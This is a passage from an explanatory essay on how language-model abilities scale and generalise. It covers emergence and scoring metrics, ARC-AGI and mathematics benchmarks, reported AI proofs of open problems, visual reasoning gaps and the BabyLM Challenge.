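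The evidence fits this account well. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the claimed jumps appeared under two scores that give either full marks or nothing. Schaeffer and colleagues then rescored answers from GPT-3 family models to multiplication and addition problems by counting the wrong symbols. On this score, the models improved smoothly with size. When the researchers used many more questions, even the small models got some problems completely right.

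They also produced a jump deliberately. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild pictures, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted a picture as rebuilt only if its error was below a chosen cut-off, the ability seemed to appear suddenly.

Schaeffer told Stanford HAI that bigger models perform better, but that he knew of no evidence that they are more than the sum of their parts. "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" is more cautious and accepts that language models may have some emergent abilities, but it makes a strong case that their arithmetic improves gradually with scale.

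However, people often care about the all-or-nothing score. A bill with one wrong digit is wrong, and counting wrong digits scores 5,001 and 9,000 equally when the right answer is 5,000. So the ability to produce correct sums really can appear quickly. Researchers can use the smooth score to estimate when this will happen, by measuring how often small models get each step right and how fast that is improving.

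### Jumps that survive a change of score

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument, replying that many jumps occur on multiple-choice tests, where the model makes a single choice and there are no probabilities of successive steps to multiply. But multiple-choice scoring is also all-or-nothing. If a model's probability for the right option rises from 24% to 26%, that can be just enough to overtake the other three options and change its score on the question from zero to one.

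A better test is to look at the probabilities themselves, as Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, did. They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and compared each model's loss with its results on 12 tests. On MMLU the models stayed at the guessing rate of 25% until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. The probability they gave to the right option followed the same pattern, so the scoring rule can't be the whole explanation. (The figure of 2.2 isn't comparable with the losses calculated for Chinchilla, because the training text was different.)

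One continuous score, the Brier score, did improve before the threshold. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth. But a model can improve its Brier score without getting better at picking the right answer, by replacing high probabilities on wrong answers with an equal probability for every option.

Unlike on the exams, the models improved smoothly from the start on the RACE reading test and the pronoun problems in WinoGrande. On school mathematics problems, they began to improve at roughly the same threshold as on MMLU. Du and colleagues suggest that difficulty explains the difference, since a reading test supplies the article that contains the answer, while MMLU requires knowledge from many fields. If so, steady progress on reading tests is a poor guide to when harder abilities will appear.

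Even on MMLU, scores stayed flat up to the threshold and then rose gradually rather than jumping. Nobody could have predicted that rise from the earlier flat scores.

### Sudden changes inside a network

Researchers have also looked for sudden changes in how networks work. The best-known example is the induction head, which lets a language model continue a pattern it has already seen in the same text. It takes two attention heads working together. Suppose a story contains the words "Rover barked", and later the name "Rover" appears again:

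1. The first head attaches a note to "barked", recording that the word before it was "Rover".
2. When the model reaches the second "Rover", the other head looks back for a word whose note says "Rover".
3. It finds "barked" and raises the probability that "barked" comes next.

Neither head is much use for this without the other. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues reported that induction heads form during a short period of training, when models also become much better at using earlier text to predict what follows.

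In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied when such patterns appear in Pythia, a family of small language models with ten training runs at each size, each with different random starting values. One task was to continue a repeated list of numbers. Some runs at the smaller sizes never learned it, while all ten runs did at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Within a run, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. Larger models learned the task sooner on average, but the timing varied a lot from run to run.

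To find the cause, the researchers recorded which earlier words each attention head used just after the ability appeared. They then imposed the patterns from 16 heads on a copy of the model saved just before the ability appeared. This recovered most of the ability, so the main obstacle had been learning which earlier words to use.

These results may explain why jumps are so hard to predict. Developers usually train a very large model only once. If chance affects whether a model learns an ability, training one model at each size can make the ability seem to appear at a particular size, when larger models are just more likely to learn it. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found the same split among networks trained to add. Some runs did well and others badly, and the two groups remained distinct when the researchers used a continuous score.

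Sudden learning is also compatible with a smooth fall in loss. In another experiment, Baherwani and colleagues gave a small network 16 zeros and ones and trained it to produce 16 more, each of which depended on three of the originals. Its loss stayed flat for long periods and then dropped sharply. The drop they examined came when the network found the right three inputs for one more output. Ordinary text contains a huge number of patterns, and Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that if a model learns each one suddenly but at different times, the drops could add up to a smooth curve.

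One especially sudden change is called grokking. Alethea Power and colleagues trained small networks on simple arithmetic-like problems. The networks memorised all the training examples but still did no better than chance on new problems. After much more training on the same examples, they began to get the new problems right too. Du and colleagues think something similar may happen within large models, which could master one pattern, such as addition, while still learning most of their training text.

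Some sudden transitions are real and can't be explained by how abilities are scored. But researchers have seen them most clearly in small networks that copy lists or do simple arithmetic. Nobody has yet traced an ability like following the plot of a novel to a similar transition.

### More is different

The physicist Philip Anderson argued in his 1972 essay "More Is Different" that large collections of simple parts behave in ways that need new concepts to describe, even though the parts still obey the same laws. Wei and colleagues cite the essay as the source of their definition of emergence, in which changes in quantity lead to changes in quality.

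Krakauer and colleagues think AI researchers have adopted the slogan but misunderstood the idea behind it. Krakauer's group uses emergence to mean that a system has reorganised so that a simpler description is enough to predict what it does. For example, an engineer can predict how water flows through a pipe from its pressure and volume, without tracking individual molecules. This kind of change can be gradual. Conversely, a program that doesn't run until its last line is written improves suddenly when that line is added, but nobody would call that emergence.

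On this view, a jump in a test score is weak evidence of internal reorganisation, because a large model might have just accumulated more special-purpose tricks, which Krakauer and colleagues call "more is more". Before calling a change "more is different", they want to see a compact new representation inside the network and evidence that the network uses it. They wrote that nobody yet knows which tasks models will master just by getting larger and which need this sort of reorganisation.

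Some findings come close to what Krakauer and colleagues ask for. The order markers that Prakash and colleagues found in Llama are compact, work for new names and drinks, and change the model's answer when researchers transplant them. The attention patterns in Pythia pass a similar test. Neither finding would convince Krakauer and colleagues that language models are intelligent, since they reserve that word for solving a wide range of problems quickly and with little effort. They point out that a calculator has many abilities, but a mathematician can do more with less effort.

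Still, if growth alone can reorganise a network, two systems can differ in kind while the gap between them is one of degree. One may have a general procedure that the other lacks, even though more training with the same method would produce it. Showing that a model lacks something essential therefore does not show that the next model will need a new idea. GPT-3's failure on Word in Context looked like evidence that a new idea was needed, but a larger model's results overturned it.

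A smoothly falling loss also does not justify optimism about any particular ability, which may never appear or may appear only at a scale no one can afford. While a model's score on a task stays flat, researchers cannot tell from the score whether the ability will appear with ten times the compute or never. They need either a finer measurement or some knowledge of what the network is learning.

### Forecasting abilities

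Finer measurement has made abilities somewhat easier to predict. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a method called PassUntil, which can measure very low success rates on individual questions. It can distinguish a model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts from one that never solves it, and results from small models can then help predict those of larger ones. Other researchers forecast in two stages, first from compute to loss and then from loss to test scores. Even so, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) concludes that reliable prediction of task performance remains a challenge. One difficulty, as *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out, is that training after the text-prediction stage can change a model's scores a great deal without changing the compute used in that stage.

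Another approach is to join many benchmarks into one index. Each benchmark is useful for only a short time, because early models all score near zero and later ones all score near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They gave each model a capability *c*, and each benchmark a difficulty *d* and a steepness *s*, and chose the values that best fitted this formula:

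score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*c* − *d*)))

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI keeps up to date, is based on the idea that a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The index can compare models that never took the same test by using the scores of other models that took both tests.

GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 has 2.65. WinoGrande, which sets the zero point, has a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1, so the formula predicts scores of 83% and 93%. On a hypothetical harder benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a steepness of 3, GPT-4 would score 6% and GPT-5 would score 61%. The same increase in capability would look like modest progress on WinoGrande and a breakthrough on the harder benchmark.

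The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 a year, in a nearly straight line, although the formula doesn't include time or compute. This supports the view that progress is steady overall. But averaging over many tests smooths out jumps, much as averaging over many words does for the loss, so a straight line doesn't show that each ability grew steadily. Ho and colleagues also acknowledge that no single number captures everything a model can do. For example, Claude models did better than their index predicted on a programming benchmark but worse on one that uses images, where Google's Gemini models did better than predicted.

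The index is least reliable for the hardest benchmarks, where every model is still on the flat part of the curve. Ho and colleagues suspected that they had overestimated the difficulty of these tests. The best score on FrontierMath then more than doubled in the first nine months of 2026, according to Todd's figures. AI may have been improving faster than before, or models may have reached the steep part of that benchmark's curve, and we can't tell which from the scores on one test. An index can also keep rising while an ability that few of its benchmarks test, such as storing new memories, stays at zero.

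## Whether models can reason about problems unlike those they were trained on

One of the most common complaints about language models is that they recombine what they saw in training and fail on anything new. Rising average scores can't settle whether this is true. The complaint is partly about how models work and partly about what they can't do. If they do fail on anything new, more training only makes more problems familiar, and any job that regularly produces unfamiliar ones will need a new method.

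### Ways to make a problem new

No problem is new in every respect. Even a newly written story about a dog in the rain involves familiar things, so the useful question is how much a problem differs from those a model was trained on. Researchers have tried to test models on unfamiliar problems by keeping test items secret, altering familiar problems, making puzzles larger, and asking questions that nobody has answered.

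In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues altered a familiar problem by asking GPT-4 to add numbers in base 9, which uses the digits 0 to 8 and carries at nine, so 27 + 62 makes 100 instead of 89. GPT-4 was almost perfect in base 10 and made many more mistakes in base 9. The drop shows that the model's accuracy depends heavily on practice. But most people would also do worse in base 9, so it doesn't show that the model had no grasp of carrying.

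Each approach to testing this has a drawback. A secret test item may closely resemble many practice items. An altered problem may be harder as well as less familiar, and a bigger puzzle may mostly test whether a model can carry out many steps without a mistake. Nobody can answer an open research question from memory, but so few people can answer one at all that it can't be used to compare models with an ordinary person.

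### Filling in the green shapes

In one puzzle from the test now called ARC-AGI, each example is a pair of grids. The first grid has green squares on a black background, forming loops and stray lines. The second is the same, except that the black squares inside the loops are yellow. The solver gets a new grid and must produce the matching second grid, with every square correct. Most people quickly see that the rule is to color the enclosed black squares yellow. The examples also show that green squares touching only at their corners still form a closed loop, while a line with a gap does not.

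François Chollet published 800 such puzzles in 2019 and kept another 200 hidden. He argued that practice can produce almost any skill, so a test of intelligence should give each solver a rule it has not practised and assume very little knowledge. The puzzles use no words and rely on things that small children understand, such as objects, counting, simple geometry and goals.

A second version came out in March 2025, with puzzles that combine several rules or apply a rule differently depending on context. People averaged about 64% on the first version and 60% on the second, where at least two people had solved every puzzle within two attempts. Testing people cost about $17 per puzzle. The main results for machines were:

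| Version | Date | System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | |
| 1 | 2020 | Best contest entry | about 20% | |
| 1 | November 2024 | Best prize-winning contest entry | 53.5% | about $0.25 |
| 1 | December 2024 | Preview of OpenAI's o3 | 75.7% | about $200 |
| 2 | March 2025 | Preview of OpenAI's o3 (estimate) | 4% | about $200 |
| 2 | November 2025 | Best contest entry | 24% | $0.20 |
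| 2 | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| 2 | December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with added software | 54% | about $30 |
| 2 | February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | $13.62 |
| 2 | December 2026 | Best contest entry | 91.25% | |

The contest entries and the commercial models faced different sets of hidden puzzles, so small differences between them mean little.

### What produced each jump

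The winning program in the 2020 contest searched through combinations of hand-written operations, such as "rotate" and "fill", for one that turned every example's first grid into its second. It used no language model. By 2024 the best entries used test-time training, in which a neural network trains briefly on a puzzle's examples, and on rotated and recoloured copies of them, before trying to solve it.

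OpenAI trained o3, the model behind the December 2024 result, by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. It scored 75.7%, then 87.5% in a second run that used 172 times as much compute. OpenAI had also trained it on three quarters of the public practice puzzles. That is legitimate, since the puzzles exist for practice, but it makes the comparison with people less direct. The model scored only about 4% on the second version of the test, which suggests that it had learned to handle one fairly narrow style of puzzle.

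*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) credits refinement loops with much of the following year's progress. In a typical loop, a model writes a short program that might be the rule, runs it on the examples, checks which squares are wrong, and tries again. A puzzle with three examples gives the model three chances to catch a bad rule before it answers. The software that scored 54% used Gemini 3 Pro in a loop like this.

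By December 2026, the top scores on the test were close to the maximum. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the contest with 91.25%, up from 24.03% for the previous winner, and that four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize. These systems ran offline, so they could not use the largest commercial models. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a rival entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Several copies of an open model each wrote and tested programs in separate workspaces, and another stage inspected and revised their answers. The run took 12 hours on four modest graphics processors, or about 12 processor-minutes per puzzle if it covered all 240 contest puzzles. Frieder found no single cause for the result and attributed it to many choices about design, training and fitting a large model onto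 small hardware.

Preparation also explains some of the improvement. ARC Prize's analysis of the 2025 results noted that Gemini 3's reasoning referred to the colours that stand for each number in ARC puzzles, though the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor colours. ARC data must therefore have been well represented in its training. Even if the hidden puzzles stayed secret, developers knew the style and could generate as many similar puzzles as they liked. Chollet had wanted to exclude skill gained through this kind of training.

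Much simpler systems can also solve some of the puzzles. Case and Danger report in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that a program with no neural network scored 13.33% on the second version's public puzzles, at a cost of $0.000035 per puzzle. It looks for the shortest program that reproduces the examples. Faisal mentions a network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that reached 35.69%. So a score of 20 or 30% requires neither language nor much knowledge. The scores near 90% are better evidence of reasoning, because no known trick produces scores close to that.

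### Games without instructions

The third version, from March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games that have no stated rules or goal. A player has to press buttons to find out what they do, work out what counts as winning, and then plan. People can finish every game. Scores also depend on efficiency, so a system that takes ten times as many actions on a level as the human baseline earns only about 1% for that level.

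At first, models failed almost completely. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes an analysis of 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both scored below 1%. The analysis traced the low scores to recurring reasoning errors. In the spring of 2026, these results seemed to strongly support the prediction that models fail on new kinds of problems.

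In July OpenAI found that the test's software was partly responsible for the poor results. Its model GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, yet did badly on these simple games. The standard setup discarded the model's reasoning after each move, so the model repeatedly had to work out what it had been doing. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when the company kept the reasoning and let the model condense long histories to make room for new moves, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

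Newer models improved under both setups:

| Model | Standard setup | Reasoning kept between moves |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

The standard setup is fairer for comparing companies' models with one another because it lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other setup seems fairer for comparing models with people, because a person doesn't lose their train of thought after every move. Even under the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, far above the spring scores, so the settings can't account for the whole improvement.

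According to ARC Prize, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The full test cost about $26,000 at the highest reasoning effort and $48,000 at medium effort, where the model scored only 38.6%. The highest effort was less expensive because the model reasoned longer before each move and so needed fewer moves.

The contest systems stored information in other ways. ARC Prize's first milestone prize for the new version covered the contest up to 30 June. It went to a small model that turned each game into Python variables and played by writing and running code. Frieder's system kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard without any training on the test games.

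These games show that models can work out unfamiliar rules, but the games are simple and predictable. A button always does the same thing under the same conditions, and a player can try anything without doing damage. The rules are new, but they involve familiar parts such as objects, counting and keys that open doors. Chollet chose them so that people and machines would start on equal terms. A perfect score is therefore little evidence of how well models would handle situations where the parts themselves are unfamiliar.

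### Oliver's kiwis

Some of the sceptics' best evidence comes from altering school mathematics problems. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple took 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular collection of primary-school mathematics problems, and made 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. A model that understands a problem should do equally well on every version.

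GPT-4o scored less than a point lower on the new versions than on the original questions, while some small models scored up to about nine points lower. Desi Ivanova and colleagues (2025) objected that with only 100 questions, many of these differences could be due to chance. They also pointed out that the new versions often used larger numbers, which makes the arithmetic harder.

Performance fell much further when Mirzadeh and colleagues added a detail that sounds relevant but isn't. In one problem, the task is to find how many kiwis Oliver has after picking 44 on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday. The added detail is that five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average.

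The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Across the full set of such problems, accuracy fell by about 66 percentage points for Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini model, 32 for GPT-4o, and 17.5 for o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length.

Every number in a school maths problem usually matters, so a model trained on thousands of them will tend to use the five small kiwis in its calculation. Some children would make the same mistake, but they could probably explain, if asked, that small kiwis are still kiwis. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that showing models several examples with irrelevant details hardly helped. The failure resembles a much smaller version of Dreyfus's horse race, because the difficulty is in seeing which facts are relevant.

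The difference between the drops is evidence against a permanent barrier. GPT-4o and o1-preview came out within a few months of each other, but o1-preview, which had more training in reasoning, lost about half as much. Harder tests from 2026 are a better guide to current models, because they use research problems, which also contain facts that may not matter.

### Discs and riverbanks

In June 2025 another group at Apple, including Parshin Shojaee and Mirzadeh, published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle and varied the puzzles' size to see where performance broke down.

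One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player must move a stack of discs of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three discs need seven and ten discs need 1,023. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy was nearly perfect with five discs but fell to zero by about ten. As the puzzles approached the size at which models failed, the models also began to reason for less time, though they could have continued. Telling the models how to solve the puzzle made little difference.

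The headlines said that these models could not really reason. But a steady rate of small slips would also produce a collapse, for the same reason that mistakes pile up in long answers. Suppose a model knows the method perfectly and gets each move wrong 1% of the time:

| Discs | Moves | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 93% |
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

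If only perfect solutions count, the model appears to lose the ability to solve the Tower of Hanoi between five discs and ten, even though it makes each move the same way. A person writing out the 1,023 moves for ten discs by hand would probably make a mistake too.

Within days, Alex Lawsen, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, published a reply titled *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, with an AI model credited as co-author. He pointed out that models can write only a limited amount, and that they sometimes wrote that they were stopping because the list was too long. A full solution for 15 discs has 32,767 moves. When he asked instead for a short program to print the moves, models wrote one correctly.

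The output limit can't explain every failure. At roughly ten tokens per move, a ten-disc Tower of Hanoi solution takes about 10,000 tokens, well within the 64,000 that Claude could use. Asking for a program also changes the test, because that program appears in many textbooks and websites.

Lawsen's other objection, about a river-crossing puzzle, was decisive for the larger versions. In the puzzle, several actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but Apple's team had tested models on these versions and counted every answer as a failure.

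That does not explain the failures on smaller versions. With three pairs and a boat for two, the puzzle can be solved in 11 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to solve it, though it could manage a Tower of Hanoi puzzle that takes 31. Apple's team suggested that the web has many solutions to the Tower of Hanoi and few to river crossings of this size. This comparison is the study's strongest evidence for the view that models depend on what they saw in training.

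*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated both experiments with some changes. For the Tower of Hanoi, Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues let models work in stages so that the length of a single answer no longer mattered, but the models still ran into trouble at around eight discs. On river crossings that do have a solution, models handled more than 100 pairs. The apparent failure of reasoning on river crossings was therefore largely a fault in the test, while the failure on the Tower of Hanoi was partly real.

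Later in 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues showed how to avoid these slips. They split a 20-disc Tower of Hanoi into single moves, had several copies of a fairly weak OpenAI model propose each move, and accepted a move only once it led by enough votes. The system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. Because the researchers had given it the strategy, the experiment shows that a system built from unreliable parts can carry out a very long plan, but it doesn't test whether the system can devise one. Current agents take the simpler approach of writing a program and running it. The ARC games are a better test of whether they can devise a plan, because nobody has published the method for solving them.

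### Problems nobody had solved

Models' results on open mathematics problems in late 2026 are the strongest evidence against the prediction that models fail on new problems, because open problems have no answers to recall.

The best-known case is the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. It concerns the zeta function, a formula that encodes the prime numbers. According to the hypothesis, all the interesting points at which this function equals zero lie on a single line (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). If so, the primes are spread about as evenly as they could be. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the standard estimate is about 130 too high. The hypothesis implies that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the number one counts up to.

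In the summer of 2026 a member of Anthropic's staff asked an unreleased version of Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which states that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. Claude failed, but it made progress on a related question. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the zeros are on the line, and Claude raised this lower bound to 67.2%. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) states that two of the company's mathematicians validated the paper and wrote a shorter version for experts, and that Claude also wrote a proof that a computer could check. Anthropic did not expect these techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis.

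On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced a full proof that he had found with Claude. The proof also covers a wider family of functions. Alpöge guided much of the work. He had been preparing for this problem since he was a student, and he combined two ideas in a simplified setting, then directed the work towards the part of the real problem that resembled it. Claude then went further than he could have alone, suggesting steps that astonished him and carrying out technical work in a branch of number theory he had not mastered. The effort took about six weeks.

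The proof came as 175,187 files for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that when he checked the proof at the University of Waterloo, all the files compiled and a second, independently written checker also accepted it. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues, again working with Claude, cut the proof from about 17 million lines to about 76,000. Computers have checked the proof far more thoroughly than people have understood it. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide still leaves 13 steps to be written up in ordinary mathematical language.

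People seem to have contributed less to the next result. When a globe spins, points on its axis stay on the axis, and points on the plane through its equator stay on that plane. Mathematicians call such a line or plane an invariant subspace. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) explains that every linear transformation of a finite-dimensional space over the complex numbers has one. For decades nobody knew whether this was also true in Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional space with ordinary notions of length and angle.

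On 2 December Anthropic published a counterexample to the invariant subspace problem, a transformation whose only invariant subspaces of the required kind are the trivial ones. An internal Claude model found it by joining an endless series of small blocks. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved its presentation. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an outside group's reconstruction of the proof, which three separate checkers accepted. The auditors also dropped one of the theorem's conditions, which makes the statement false, and the proof failed, as it should. Two preprints from 2023 had argued that no such counterexample could exist, so a model that only repeated the recent literature might have given the wrong answer.

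In late November, Anthropic and OpenAI released, a few hours apart, their models' proofs of a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in 1979. It concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Computers can find the determinant of a huge table quickly, and the proofs established that there is no similarly fast way to find the permanent. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* notes that many experts saw this as a step towards settling whether P equals NP, a more famous question that remains open.

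### Recombination and selection

These proofs don't refute the first half of the complaint, and models may well work by recombining what they have learned. The Riemann proof builds on a method that Sergei Stepanov devised in the 1960s for a related problem, and the invariant subspace counterexample uses blocks that shift numbers along, a standard tool. Human mathematicians also build on earlier methods. If recombining old ideas is enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis, we can no longer infer much about what a model will fail to do from the fact that it recombines ideas.

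A better objection is that we mostly hear about the successes. A model that solved one open problem in a thousand would still make headlines if companies tried it on enough problems, and companies rarely publish the failures. To judge reliability, we need to know how many problems the models attempted.

In two tests, the total number of problems is known. One is FrontierMath, where models scored 94% on problems that are mostly unpublished. The other is *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., October 2026), which gave GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert up to about a day. It got 49 of the final answers right, at an average cost of less than $3. Several answers that the graders first marked wrong turned out to be right. The model had found errors in the human solutions, which it would not have done if it could only reproduce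 worked examples.

But people had written these problems and made sure each had a definite answer. That removes a large part of a physicist's job, which is to notice that something needs explaining and turn it into a question that calculation can answer.

### When nobody can mark the answer

Every success described so far has been on a problem where answers can be checked exactly. A program can check whether a grid is correct, whether a game has ended, and whether a Lean proof is valid. These checks help with training, and they also let a model discard bad attempts at a new problem.

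ARC Prize made a similar distinction when it announced its 2026 results. According to Faisal, its team said AI could now work exhaustively through open problems "once they are formalised". It plans to release a fourth version of its benchmark in early 2027 that will test whether AI can invent new ideas. Hassabis's general relativity test has the same purpose. Einstein's equations can be checked, but before he had them, nobody could have written down the problem they solved.

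Evidence about open-ended tasks is scarcer and more mixed. On the Remote Labor Index, where human judges grade freelance projects, even the best agent still fails on more than half of them. Many of these projects are routine for the people who do them. They also involve handling large design files and working with video, so a failure does not necessarily mean that the model couldn't cope with something new. But the results do suggest that the ability to solve hard problems transfers unevenly to jobs whose output can't be checked exactly.

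### What a three-year-old can see

Some of the clearest failures have come from tasks much easier than any of these. Eunice Yiu, the child psychologist Alison Gopnik and their colleagues devised KiVA (2024), a test that uses pictures of everyday objects. For example, a child sees one toy turn into two, then must choose the picture that shows the same thing happening to a different toy. Yiu's team asked what had changed, how it had changed, and what the same change would do to a new object.

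The models tested, including OpenAI's o1, were fairly good at saying what had changed. They were worse at saying how it had changed, and worst at applying the same change to something new. Children aged three to five did much better than the models. The o1 model handled changes in colour and size better than changes in number, rotation and reflection.

*BabyVision* (January 2026) found a similar gap with 388 questions on basic visual skills, such as following a line through a tangle or spotting which shape is different. Adults averaged 94.1%, while the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%, lower than six-year-olds. Around the same time, models were overtaking the average person on the second version of ARC, which also seems to be a visual test.

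The likely explanation is that models usually receive each ARC grid as rows of numbers, which suit a language model very well, rather than as a picture. Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues (2025) compared the two formats on ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles in the same style. With numbers, the best models matched people's accuracy, although the models' stated rules were based on accidental features of the grids more often than people's were. With pictures, accuracy fell sharply. Even then, a good share of the models' stated rules were correct, but the models failed to apply them.

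That result points to a weakness in vision more than in reasoning. A model that correctly explains "fill in the enclosed shapes" and then colours the wrong squares has understood something about the puzzle. The distinction makes little practical difference for a robot or a video editor, because the output is wrong either way. But it matters to whether the gap is one of degree or of kind, because better vision could come from more and better training pictures, without any new theory of reasoning.

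These visual results are also nearly a year old or older. Scores on the third version of ARC rose from under 1% to over 99% within six months, so a gap measured in January 2026 may have shrunk or closed by December. Mitchell and others who accept Moravec's paradox would expect the visual gap to close more slowly than the gap in mathematics did, because proofs can be checked mechanically, while nobody has written down most of what a three-year-old knows about turning a toy around.

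## How much a child and a machine need to learn

A three-year-old who can work out how a toy would look if it were turned has heard at most about 36 million words, while language models train on trillions. This difference is a big part of why Chollet and Sutskever think machines still lack something.

### Counting the words

Frank (2023), a Stanford psychologist, estimated in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* that children hear between 100,000 and a million words a month, depending on how much the people around them talk. That comes to between 12 million and 120 million words over ten years. Frank estimated that a keen reader could add about ten million words a year, so a child who reads at that rate from age five could reach 170 million by age ten. Wilcox, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Bigger is not always better*, use a narrower range of three to seven million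 words a year, or 30 to 70 million by age ten.

A token of English is about three quarters of a word on average. Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, trained on up to 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words. Many companies keep these figures secret, so it has to stand in for newer models here:

| Model | Training text | Compared with a talkative home | Compared with a quiet home |
|---|---|---|---|
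| Chinchilla (2022) | 1.4 trillion tokens | 9,000 times as much | 90,000 times as much |
| Llama 3 (2024) | 15 trillion tokens | 90,000 times as much | 900,000 times as much |

The gap is therefore a factor of 10,000 to a million. In a later talk, *Bridging the data gap between children and AI models*, Frank (2025) put it at 1,000 or 10,000 at least, and sometimes a million. The Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots* (2025) says that a person learning language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. At Frank's upper rate, a person would take in about 1.1 trillion words in that time, close to the amount Chinchilla was trained on. Taking in Llama 3's training text at the same rate would require more than 900,000 years.

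These ratios overstate what a machine needs to match a child. About 17% of Llama 3's training text was computer code and about 8% was in languages other than English, and the model also learned a lot of law and chemistry that no ten-year-old knows. A more useful question is what a machine can learn from the number of words a child encounters.

### The BabyLM Challenge

Researchers have run a contest on this question, the BabyLM Challenge, every year since 2023. Its Strict track allows 100 million words of training text, and its Strict-Small track allows 10 million. The organisers supply a mixture of speech to children, children's books, film subtitles, other conversation and simple encyclopedia articles, but contestants can use other text.

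The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, like "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. People score about 90% individually and 96% by majority vote.

| Model | Round | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best baseline | 2023 | 63% | 75% |
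| ELC-BERT (winner) | 2023 | 80% | 85% |
| GPT-BERT (winner) | 2024 | 81% | 86% |
| GPT-2 baseline | 2026 | 65% | 75% |
| SubSegGPT | 2026 | 69% | 78% |

ELC-BERT was a modified BERT that handled a word's position separately from its content. It was also trained on the 100 million words more than 450 times over, and on the 10 million more than 2,000 times. When Wilcox and colleagues retrained it on the larger set with only 20 passes, it scored 83%, about the same as competing models. GPT-BERT learned both to fill in hidden words and to predict the next one. A third of its text came from a collection generated by a larger language model, so it benefited indirectly from a model trained on far more words than any child hears or reads.

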